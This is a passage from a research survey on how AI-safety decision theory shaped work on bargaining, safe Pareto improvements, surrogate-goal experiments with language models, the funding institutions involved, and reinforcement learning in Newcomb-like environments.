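Ordinary chicken without the option to concede has no spare value to share, because every outcome except a crash already has a total payoff of 6. The players can instead sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both tokens are "dare". If that happens, they avoid the real crash, receive 6 in total and pay the holder 24, so each still ends up with −9, as in a crash. An outsider who expects this to happen one time in 36 would pay up to 2/3 for the security. If the players split that price equally, each gains 1/3 in every outcome.

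DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution to the selection problem. Their programs can accept a set of outcomes instead of a single replacement, and can choose that set after reading the other player's program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

In the scheduling game, the first player's worst payoff in any efficient outcome is 1, which they get in slot 2. When the programs would otherwise fail to agree, the first player can therefore add slot 3 to their set without accepting less than they would get in the second player's favourite outcome. The second player can do the same, and if both do, each is guaranteed at least 1. The first player's set has to depend on the second player's program, because if it always included slot 3, the fixed rule might pick slot 3 when the first player could have got something better.

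DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, players always have a reason to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each of them their worst efficient payoff, but that players cannot be guaranteed more in general. This guarantee can be weak. If two countries are dividing a territory and giving all of it to either one is efficient, each is guaranteed only a payoff of 0. This rules out net losses from war, but the countries could still dispute the whole division.

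### Credibility and the opponent's response

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the delegates' instructions are public and binding. If Alice doubts that Bob's agent will respond to threats to burn money, she has no reason to make them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that need only promises that others can check afterwards, such as a promise to disarm. An outsider can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to someone who decides, for example, whether two people play chicken or a game that pays each $5.

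Making agents' code readable would help make their commitments credible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that it could also make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive. If agents have already committed to fighting over incompatible demands, it may be too late for them to agree on safer instructions.

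An opponent may also respond to the change itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open what happens when one side moves first, since its decision to renegotiate could reveal private information. For instance, an opponent might conclude that a country eager for safer instructions fears war, and demand more.

The delegates may not treat the two games as equivalent either. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that context and the names of actions can influence people's choices. In the desert example, a commission might send its leader to make a demand more readily than it would send an army, even if its contract attached the same penalty to both kinds of conflict. Oesterheld and Conitzer also say that the assumption about dominated actions becomes implausible if the delegates can make their own commitments.

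### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can treat harmful and harmless threats alike. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had a normal threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner pays for a listing in a business directory, and in the alternative version it threatens to burn its own money instead.

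They compared four methods. The first was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning the model on examples of the desired responses. The third split the task into three prompts. The model first classified whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as a normal one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth added fine-tuning for the rewriting step. Separating the steps matters because a model may be less likely to give in when its prompt shows that the threat is harmless.

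Oesterheld and colleagues measured success by sampling each model 20 times per scenario and comparing how often it gave in to the two kinds of threat. The rates matched most closely with fine-tuning, slightly less closely with the three-step method, and much less closely with the simple prompt. The three-step result for GPT-3.5 is less reliable because the model often refused to rewrite threats and gave usable answers in only 55 scenarios.

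The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios, money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so the surrogate goal should not have affected the models' choices. The three-step method changed the probability that a model would try to save the money by at most about 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed it by just over 5 points when models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when they didn't.

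In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers changed the prompt to get more varied responses to real threats and fewer concessions to pointless ones. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

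Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. Their own work tests only the agent that receives the threat. No model played Alice, the threatener, so it remains unknown whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. The agent could also only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, it is not clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

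### A problem from UDT and a solution from game theory

The updateless form of the commitment race comes directly from AI-safety decision theory. Researchers working on UDT had already raised it as a difficulty for the theory, although the underlying bargaining logic is Schelling's.

Safe Pareto improvements and conditional disclosure extend academic game theory. Concern about AI helped motivate them, but they do not derive directly from AI-safety decision theory. People worried about AI proposed surrogate goals, but the idea addresses threats in general and does not depend on FDT or UDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer place their theory in the academic setting of program equilibrium, and compare their assumption about equivalent games to work on equilibrium selection by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. DiGiovanni and colleagues take the idea of a guaranteed worst efficient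 payoff from a 1991 paper by the economist Matthew Rabin. They cite the work on cooperation by proof but use none of its theorems.

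## The people, money and institutions that carried the questions

Several researchers who worked on commitment and safe Pareto improvements also decided who got grants. Tobias Baumann, who proposed surrogate goals in 2017, and Emery Cooper, who wrote about simulation-based programs with Oesterheld and Conitzer, are two of the three managers of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*. In 2021 both were among the managers responsible for a grant to Oesterheld. One would expect such ties if AI-safety decision theory spread mainly through people and money. They are evidence that ideas could have spread this way, but they don't establish which ideas did.

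### Researchers who moved

Critch took his theorem on limited proof searches from MIRI to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where it became the basis of his 2022 paper with Dennis and Russell. Readers of that paper could use the technique without adopting the decision theory behind it.

Tracing influence by authors' names alone can also create false links between bodies of work. LaVictoire and Christiano both helped write the FairBot paper, but Christiano became better known for training AI systems with human feedback, which does not involve Löb's theorem.

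Oesterheld went from AI-safety research into a university game-theory group. By August 2021 he was in the fourth year of a doctorate at Duke University, where Conitzer was a professor. The Center on Long-Term Risk gave him $100,000 in two instalments to free up time for research and let him visit collaborators more often. Its fund managers expected him to move to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, a new lab at Carnegie Mellon University that was "focused on his current research priorities". The university had recruited Conitzer to lead it. Oesterheld became the lab's assistant director and was studying with Conitzer there when Filan (2023) first interviewed him.

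Conitzer came to philosophy independently of AI-safety researchers. He completed his doctorate in 2006 and went on to hold professorships in computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Vincent Conitzer*. He and Oesterheld published their theory of safe Pareto improvements in 2021, so they were working together before the lab opened. Oesterheld had already used program equilibrium in 2018, so he did not depend on Conitzer for it.

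Clifton moved from research into grantmaking. He wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda and was the center's executive director until January 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists him as a trustee and as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that has funded both the foundation and the center.

### One funder behind three institutions

| Institution | Start | Stated purpose | Funders |
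|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk, London | July 2013 | Address worst-case risks from advanced AI, with a focus on reducing suffering | Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland, individual donors |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2021 | Support research that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for everyone's benefit | $15 million from Macroscopic Ventures |
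| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon | First grants 2021, opened 2022 | Create a game theory suited to advanced AI agents, with a focus on cooperation | $3 million from Macroscopic Ventures, $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation |

The oldest of the three, the Center on Long-Term Risk, relied entirely on volunteers in 2013 and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency*. It was called the Foundational Research Institute until March 2020, when it changed its name and said it now aimed to build a community of researchers working to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). It was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until it became an independent British charity at the end of 2021.

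One of its funders, Open Philanthropy, didn't share that priority. In July 2019 it granted the parent charity $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation* says the funder felt "ambivalent" about the charity's work, because speculative research focused on suffering could do harm if communicated carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on goals that people with different values share. That favours research on cooperation, but not any particular decision theory. Open Philanthropy had also funded MIRI, where AI-safety decision theory originated. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records $2,652,500 in general support in February 2019.

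Macroscopic Ventures began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* lists decision theory and game theory among the fields it funded. In May 2021, Macroscopic promised the $15 million that started the Cooperative AI Foundation, and in September it promised Carnegie Mellon $3 million for Conitzer's lab. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* reports that the foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, also went to the lab, so both grants to the lab trace back to Macroscopic.

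The Cooperative AI Foundation has spread its money much more widely. Its list of grants, last updated in December 2024, has ten entries, and only the description of Conitzer's lab mentions decision theory. A Stanford project on how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another received $500,000, the same amount as Conitzer's lab. Harvard researchers received $233,264 to study how an AI system could combine many people's preferences, for example by voting. A new Oxford lab led by Jakob Foerster received £166,370 for research on agents that take into account how others learn, as Hutter's more sophisticated learners did.

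This breadth fits the foundation's leadership, which includes Allan Dafoe as a trustee and Conitzer and Edward Hughes as advisers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, whose first two authors were Dafoe and Hughes, owed little to AI-safety decision theory. According to the foundation's *Blog*, it announced a $10 million call for proposals in June 2026 with three other funders: Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency.

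### Grants and the papers that followed

The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund has made 46 grants since 2018 and often publishes its reasons for them. The table shows six of the grants that bear on decision theory, bargaining or games between programs.

| Recipient | Year and amount | Purpose | Later work on a related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2018, $27,450 | A year without teaching, to study acausal interactions between AI systems | His 2019 post on commitment races |
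| Arif Ahmed, Cambridge | 2019, $81,503 | A year without teaching, to research EDT | A planned academic book |
| Anthony DiGiovanni, Michigan | 2020–21, $83,343 | Graduate study, with time for research on multi-agent learning | Papers on conditional disclosure and safe Pareto improvements |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2021, $81,000 | A year of research on what it means for programs to cooperate | None named |
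| Michael Wellman's group, Michigan | 2021, $251,060 | Methods for designing and testing bargaining agents | None named |
| Nathaniel Sauerberg | 2023, $15,277 | Time off teaching, to study safe Pareto improvements | His 2026 paper with Oesterheld on safe Pareto improvements |

The match between grant and paper is closest for Sauerberg, who was paid to study the subject of his later paper. For Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni, the dates and subjects fit, but their grants were for general research or tuition, so the papers may not have depended on them. Many of the fund's other grants went to unrelated subjects, including wild-animal suffering, AI governance and the ethics of spreading life to other planets.

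Some of the stated reasons came directly from AI-safety decision theory. The fund's managers justified Ahmed's grant by citing Soares and Fallenstein and the part of Clifton's agenda on acausal reasoning. They hoped that work on EDT might eventually help advanced AI systems cooperate, and wanted academic philosophers to take the weaknesses of causal reasoning more seriously. Ahmed, however, had chosen the subject as an academic philosopher and had already written a book on it, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

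Stiennon planned to prove theorems in open-source game theory. The managers doubted whether his methods were ideal, but they wrote that his question was central to Clifton's agenda and that without the money he would have to work in industry. His case is stronger evidence that money affected what research got done.

Grants for research on decision theory itself have sometimes been very small. In 2023 Sylvester Kollin received £3,000 for work that included a project on updatelessness, and in 2026 Tim Parker received £1,200 to study acausal interactions between AI agents. The largest grant on the list went to Wellman for research on bargaining.

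### An appeal for acausal research

Cooper, Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen tried more directly to fund the decision theory itself. On Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, they asked for money to study how AI systems handle acausal interactions, in which agents' decisions are linked although neither causes the other. All three had worked for the Center on Long-Term Risk's summer fellowship, and they had recently published a benchmark that tests language models on decision theory.

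They wanted to make AI systems less likely to follow causal decision theory (CDT) just because of how developers train them. They argued that training several agents together usually produces behaviour like CDT, and that standard game theory assumes CDT. Once a system leans towards CDT, greater intelligence may not move it away, because a CDT agent that can influence its successors' decision theory will prefer one that resembles CDT. They planned to develop training data and other interventions, and to persuade AI companies to use them.

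Thomas Larsen, who distributed money through the site, gave to the project and later gave it the rest of his budget. He found the team unusually clear-headed, but thought it was somewhat likely to make no progress and was not sure that progress would do good. He also said that Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, does not fund this kind of work. The team had set a fairly low minimum for the appeal because it was also applying to other funders.

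About six months after Manifund approved the project, Nguyen wrote in an update that the team had not yet drawn the money but still intended to use it for Cooper's salary. The promised money had helped them plan a move to the San Francisco Bay Area. They had also turned to a broader subject, the ability of language models to reason about questions that experiments cannot settle.

By August 2026 all three were at Redwood Research, the AI-safety organisation they had named as host in the appeal. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of this broader project, on which they worked with Anthropic. Their decision-theory questions about correct reasoning make up 20% of a model's score on the index, while those about which theory a model favours do not count. The team therefore stayed together, but the index measures something much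 more general than the leaning towards CDT that the appeal set out to change.

### Workshops, fellowships and supervision

The FairBot paper came from a MIRI workshop that brought existing contributors together, while later programmes were designed to recruit new ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's Summer Research Fellowship usually brings people to London for two or three months, mainly to help their careers and secondarily to produce research. Cooper was a fellow before she became a mentor and co-wrote the paper on simulation-based programs. DiGiovanni won a place in 2020 and now leads the organisation's research on safe Pareto improvements.

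Only a minority of people there now do that research. Of the eight fellows in summer 2026, six were studying the personalities that language models develop, and only one was working on safe Pareto improvements. Her mentor was Sauerberg, who had received support from the fund for research on the subject three years earlier. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), a shortage of staff was holding the subject back, so the center planned a four-week online course in August, partly to find people to hire.

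Doctoral supervision is a longer commitment, and influence can run both ways. Conitzer supervised Oesterheld, but Oesterheld arrived with his own research programme. He also played a major part in setting up the lab, according to the Manifund funding appeal, though he helped to write it. The fund managers' remark in 2021 that the planned lab matched his priorities gives that account some support.

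### Who chose the topics

Funders influenced the subject most clearly when they paid people to work on the funders' own priorities. In its plans for 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it would build a field around bargaining between artificial learners. In October it gave Wellman a grant to extend his existing method for analysing games by simulation, with bargaining agents in mind. The grant managers hoped this would draw other machine-learning researchers to the problem, though they disagreed about the project's merit.

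The Cooperative AI Foundation asks whether the work in each proposal is "likely to be done anyway", and gives priority to research that is not. A grant therefore reflects the foundation's judgement that the work needed its support, but doesn't prove that judgement right. Conitzer already had the position and the interest to study cooperation between AI agents without a new lab. With $3.5 million he could hire postdoctoral researchers and take on more students, so the money probably affected how much of this research was done more than whether he did any.

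The third account is well supported for safe Pareto improvements and for some of the work on games between programs, where the same few people wrote the papers, trained newcomers and awarded grants. It explains why these subjects kept attracting researchers, but most of the resulting theorems extend academic game theory. Critch's move to Berkeley is the clearest case of a person bringing a proof as well as questions. The account is much weaker for cooperative AI as a whole, because the field's main foundation got its money from a funder interested in decision theory but spent most of it on other things.

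## Learning agents in Newcomb-like environments

Some of the AI-safety money went to machine learning. In 2018 the Center on Long-Term Risk and an AI-safety camp on Gran Canaria supported a project on what happens when an agent that learns by trial and error meets a predictor. The project led to a conference paper. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies much the same problem as Demski and Garrabrant's example of a security guard who learns only what happens when he steals unpredictably.

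### From thought experiment to environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Its policy π specifies the probability π(*a* | *s*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Such a model cannot represent a predictor who responds to the policy.

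Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose developers let it choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably performs better. Once many such cars are on the road and always drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars give way, and start cutting them off. The experiment compared the two styles on individual days, so it didn't measure the effect of a reputation for careful driving.

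A Newcomb-like decision process adds the policy to the standard model. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight, and two functions:

*T*(*s*, *a*, π), which gives the next state *s*′, and
*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′, π), which gives the reward.

Both functions can involve chance. The predictor is now the part of *T* and *R* that depends on π. It need not be rational, whereas game theory normally assumes that other players respond in their own best interest. Dropping that assumption suits the car example, since drivers may react to a crude idea of how the car behaves. Most of the paper's examples have a single state, so the agent faces the same choice repeatedly.

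### Why a value learner two-boxes

Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability *p*, and the predictor draws its own random sample from the same policy. The opaque box is then full with probability *p*, whichever action the agent takes. On average, one-boxing earns 1,000,000*p* dollars and two-boxing earns 1,000 dollars more.

A value-based learner keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of what each action earns. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, it updates the estimate:

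*Q*(*a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*a*) + α*r*,

where α is the learning rate. It then favours the action with the higher estimate. If *p* is 0.9, the estimates approach $900,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing, so the agent starts to two-box more often. When *p* has fallen to 0.5, the estimates approach $500,000 and $501,000, and two-boxing still looks $1,000 better. The agent ends up two-boxing almost every time and earning about $1,000.

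The policy earns 999,000*p* + 1,000 dollars on average, so the learner earns less as it moves towards two-boxing. It cannot detect this from its two estimates, because they fall together. It behaves like a CDT agent that treats the contents of the box as fixed, although it has no beliefs about causes.

### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if it uses only actions that are best given that the environment expects that same policy. Write *q*_π(*a* | *s*) for the true value of taking action *a* in state *s* when the agent otherwise follows π. Then π is ratifiable if, in every state,

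π(*a* | *s*) > 0 only when *q*_π(*a* | *s*) is the highest value available in *s*.

The idea comes from philosophers who distinguish a decision from the act it leads to and hold that a rational decision must still look best after one has made it. Here the policy is the decision and the sampled action is the act.

Bell and colleagues prove that a value learner can settle only on ratifiable policies if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must become accurate if its policy settles. Second, it must eventually choose the actions with the highest estimates almost all the time. If the agent settled on a policy that was not ratifiable, some other action would earn more, its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would move away from the policy. Common methods such as Q-learning meet the first condition if they keep trying every action, use suitable learning rates and face an environment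 that responds continuously to the policy.

| Problem | Best policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always one-box | Always two-box |
| Death in Damascus: Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be | Pick each of two cities half the time | The same |
| Coordination with a twin: each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, otherwise 0 | Always A | Always A; always B; A one-third of the time |
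| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Always cooperate | Always defect |

In the last two rows, the twin draws its move from the agent's policy, independently of the agent's own draw. The final row follows from a general result in the paper that, in a symmetric game against such a twin, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players following it is a Nash equilibrium. This result is relevant to language models trained by reinforcement learning in twin dilemmas. The third row shows that a learner can also get stuck on the worse of two ratifiable policies.

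An agent that stops exploring needs accurate estimates only for the actions it keeps taking, so it could go on one-boxing if it gave up two-boxing early. But that would be luck, and it could just as easily have stuck with a bad action.

### Learners that never settle

Every continuous Newcomb-like decision process has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach it. A common method, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for a small and shrinking share of random moves. In Death in Damascus, ε-greedy can't converge, because the only ratifiable policy is an even mix of the two cities and the method always strongly favours one.

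Another method, softmax, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/τ). The "temperature" τ falls over time, so the agent increasingly favours the action with the highest estimated value. Softmax can settle on a mixture of actions, but does not always. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy is an equal mix. Near that mix, learning pushes the agent away, and they prove that a broad class of learners will almost surely never settle on a policy.

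They also ran simulations, including one of a modified Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0, while escaping him still pays 10. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, for an average of about 6.7. They ran softmax agents at least 20,000 times for each of many cooling speeds. The agents reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, but often failed to if it fell faster.

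The other simulation used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the agent. A win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always plays rock always draws and gets 0, but paper then looks better because it would beat the opponent's rock. Once the agent mostly plays paper, scissors looks better, and so on. Playing each move with equal probability is ratifiable but averages −3. In five runs, ε-greedy agents kept cycling through the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither method ever settles in this game.

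"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" allows that value learning can still be useful in such environments. According to the paper, most real situations are probably only partly Newcomb-like. For example, most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond to its actions rather than its policy. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value learners find the best policy.

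### Rewarding whole policies

The failure in Newcomb's problem comes from assigning values to actions. A learner can instead try a whole policy for a while, record what it earns and compare that with what other policies earn. Always one-boxing earns $1,000,000 a round and always two-boxing earns $1,000, so this learner one-boxes. Bell and colleagues cite work from 2001 and 2018 in which such learners end up with the policy that EDT would recommend among those they consider.

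Such a learner one-boxes only if the predictor responds to each policy while the agent is trying it out. Suppose the predictor bases its predictions on the agent's record over the past year. If an agent with a long record of one-boxing tries two-boxing for a week, it earns $1,001,000 a round, so two-boxing looks better. The developers of the self-driving car would make the same mistake if they tested each style too briefly.

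Many modern systems adjust their policy directly by following a gradient, the direction in which reward rises fastest. This doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) deals with people who change the information they submit in response to a decision-maker's policy, and splits the gradient into one part for the policy itself and another for the way the data respond to it. Applied to Newcomb's problem, the split looks like this:

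| Effect of raising *p* | Change in average reward per unit of *p* |
|---|---|
| The agent gives up the $1,000 more often | −1,000 |
| The predictor fills the opaque box more often | +1,000,000 |
| Total | +999,000 |

A standard policy-gradient method estimates only the first part, because it compares the rewards of different actions under the current policy. It therefore moves towards two-boxing, as the value learner does. To one-box, it must also estimate the second part, which is hard when the policy has many parameters.

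*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, judges a learner only by the rewards it receives. Many theories of learning also count the rewards that the untaken option would have brought. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box then always looks like a $1,000 mistake, and an agent that avoids it gives up almost $1,000,000. The learners in this theory generally choose as EDT recommends when the environment predicts their choices.

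### Environments that run a copy of the agent

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes "extended environments", which can create copies of the agent, train them on any history and record what they do. Rewards can therefore depend on what the agent would do in situations it never encounters. A later version of the paper discusses Bell and colleagues' work and says that extended environments generalise Newcomb-like decision processes. Those processes can test only how the agent would respond to a different latest observation, whereas an extended environment can give a copy an entirely different past.

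In their version of Newcomb's problem, a copy of the agent chooses first, and the environment fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. The real agent then chooses, and the environment trains the copy on the real agent's action and reward. Standard learning agents quickly learned to one-box, although Bell and colleagues' theorem might lead one to expect two-boxing.

This is probably because the copy predicts the agent's action as well as its policy. Alexander and colleagues require two identically trained copies to act identically, for example by reading their random numbers from a shared list. When the agent experiments with two-boxing, so does the copy, and the agent gets only $1,000. It therefore estimates a higher payoff for one-boxing.

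Copying the action doesn't help in another of their environments, Tempting Button. The agent goes from room to room, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button. The agent gains 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it doesn't. In a room without a button, the environment checks what a copy of the agent would do if there were one. The agent loses 1 if the copy would push it and gains 1 if not. Always pushing averages −0.5 per room, and never pushing averages +0.5. As in counterfactual mugging, accepting a loss in one situation leads to gains in another, so a UDT agent would never push.

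Four standard learning agents did badly over 100,000 steps. Three averaged between −0.45 and −0.50, close to the result of always pushing, and the fourth, PPO, averaged −0.24. The agents learned that pushing increased their reward in the rooms with buttons, but they had no way to connect pushing to their losses elsewhere.

Alexander and colleagues also proposed a "reality check". Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken all the past actions in its history. If not, it must be a simulation, so it repeats its first action from then on. This never changes what the real agent does with a given history, but it makes the copies easier to predict. They tested the change on 25 extended environments and on versions of them with the sign of every reward reversed. It raised PPO's average score from 0.07 to 0.33 and that of another agent, DQN, from 0.52 to 0.61. But a very simple agent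 that takes the first action it hasn't yet been punished for scored highest, at 0.76. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects how unsophisticated the environments are.

### Planning for the worst case

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment and averages over them. This can go badly wrong if none of the hypotheses is true, which is likely when the environment contains predictors as complex as the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that AI-safety researchers began publishing on forums in 2020, lets an agent keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. It values each policy by its result under the least favourable hypothesis *h* in the set *H*, and picks the policy π with the highest

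min over *h* in *H* of E_*h*[reward from π].

For example, suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent chooses the second, which is guaranteed to pay out at least 40% of the time on average. Each hypothesis can still include probabilities. The agent also keeps track of the value of outcomes that its observations have ruled out. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan, which is also an aim of UDT.

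In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple one-state problems. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The agent consistently chose the best policy, which is to one-box if the accuracy is above 55% and to two-box if it is below.

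Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it calculated the value of each policy on a list, so it did not learn to one-box. Worst-case reasoning played no part either, because the environment was fully known and there was only one case to consider. The agent one-boxes because it ranks whole policies. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an EDT agent would also one-box here, but argue that it would do so for the wrong reason.

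The agent does learn in a different test, which has no predictor. The test has two slot machines, one that pays out 70% of the time and one that pays out 30% of the time. In a "safe" world the machines differ only in these odds, but in a "risky" world the better machine also occasionally costs the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents do, and one of them assigns a badly wrong one. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows which world it is.

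| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

At best, the infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs, and it does far worse when the world is usually safe. Its advantage is that a wrong guess about the danger can't mislead it. These results support caution under uncertainty but provide little evidence about Newcomb-like problems.

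### Does the design of the environment decide the answer?

One could object that these experiments can't show how an agent should choose in Newcomb's problem, because the same value learner can learn to one-box or two-box depending on how the researcher programs the predictor. In the table, it one-boxes 90% of the time.

| What the predictor does | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | The learner moves towards |
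|---|---|---|---|
| Draws its own sample from the policy | $900,000 | $901,000 | Two-boxing |
| Predicts the action itself with 99% accuracy | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-boxing |
| Runs a copy that always acts identically | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-boxing |

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor predicts the action itself, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen had already found in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that unmodified learning algorithms reach the solution with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can make its individual choices hard to predict, but anyone with its source code can still work out the probability of each choice.

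The objection is right about the philosophical dispute. Repetition also changes the problem, because the policy an agent adopts before the next prediction causes that prediction. Even a CDT agent would then choose a one-boxing policy, just as Soares and Fallenstein's CDT agent rewrites itself before someone copies it. Alexander and colleagues accept that their version does not solve the original paradox, in which the player knows how the game works. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) addresses the dispute more directly. It treats the predictor and any copies as "dependants", whose policies are functions of the agent's own, and examines whether different self-locating beliefs could lead a CDT agent to the policy that is best in advance.

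Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected value of the agent's actions. The overseer needs a decision theory for that calculation, so the agent's behaviour can reflect the overseer's theory instead of its own.

The objection weakens the engineering result much less, because the theorem is not about which decision theory is rational. Bell and colleagues proved that a widely used kind of learner can't settle on the policy that earns $1,000,000, and everyone can agree that this policy is better than one that earns $1,000.

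### Philosophers' problems and AI-safety support

AI safety provided people and money for Bell and colleagues' work on Newcomb-like decision processes, but little of its content. Bell and colleagues take Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and ratifiability from philosophy, and compare their convergence results to those for learning in games. They cite nothing on FDT or UDT, so the paper is best classed as parallel invention. Someone else might well have studied the subject without AI safety's support, since Alexander and colleagues were working on a closely related one in the same year.

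Extended environments were also invented independently. Three of the four authors worked at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, and the team started from a measure of machine intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007. The first version of their paper cites Nozick for Newcomb's problem and does not mention Bell and colleagues. The later version cites them and acknowledges comments from James Bell.

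The infra-Bayesian agent comes directly from AI-safety research. Aryal and colleagues implement definitions and an update rule from posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and describe the theory as part of agent foundations. However, they reuse a theory of learning from the same community rather than FDT or UDT itself.

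## Theories of agents that must predict themselves and each other

Infra-Bayesian learners plan for the worst case because the truth may not be among their hypotheses. Researchers at MIRI had earlier tried to construct a set of hypotheses that includes the truth even when the world contains other agents as complex as the learner. They also worked out how a reasoner with limited computing power could assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Learning theorists have since built on both.

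### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who later co-wrote the paper on commitment devices, studied Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game. Each player assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might be using, updates them after every move, and plays the best response. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each one's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning some probability, however small, on the strategy the other really uses.

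*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a simple case in which the condition holds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or forever, but will defect for good once either player defects. A player who is sure the opponent will start defecting in round 10 should start in round 9, which is a strategy of the same kind. But if the players also consider tit for tat possible, the best response may be a strategy that neither considered.

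Adding the missing strategy to the list does not solve the problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the addition changes one player's beliefs and therefore that player's best response. The new best response may be missing from the other player's list, and adding it there can cause the same problem again.

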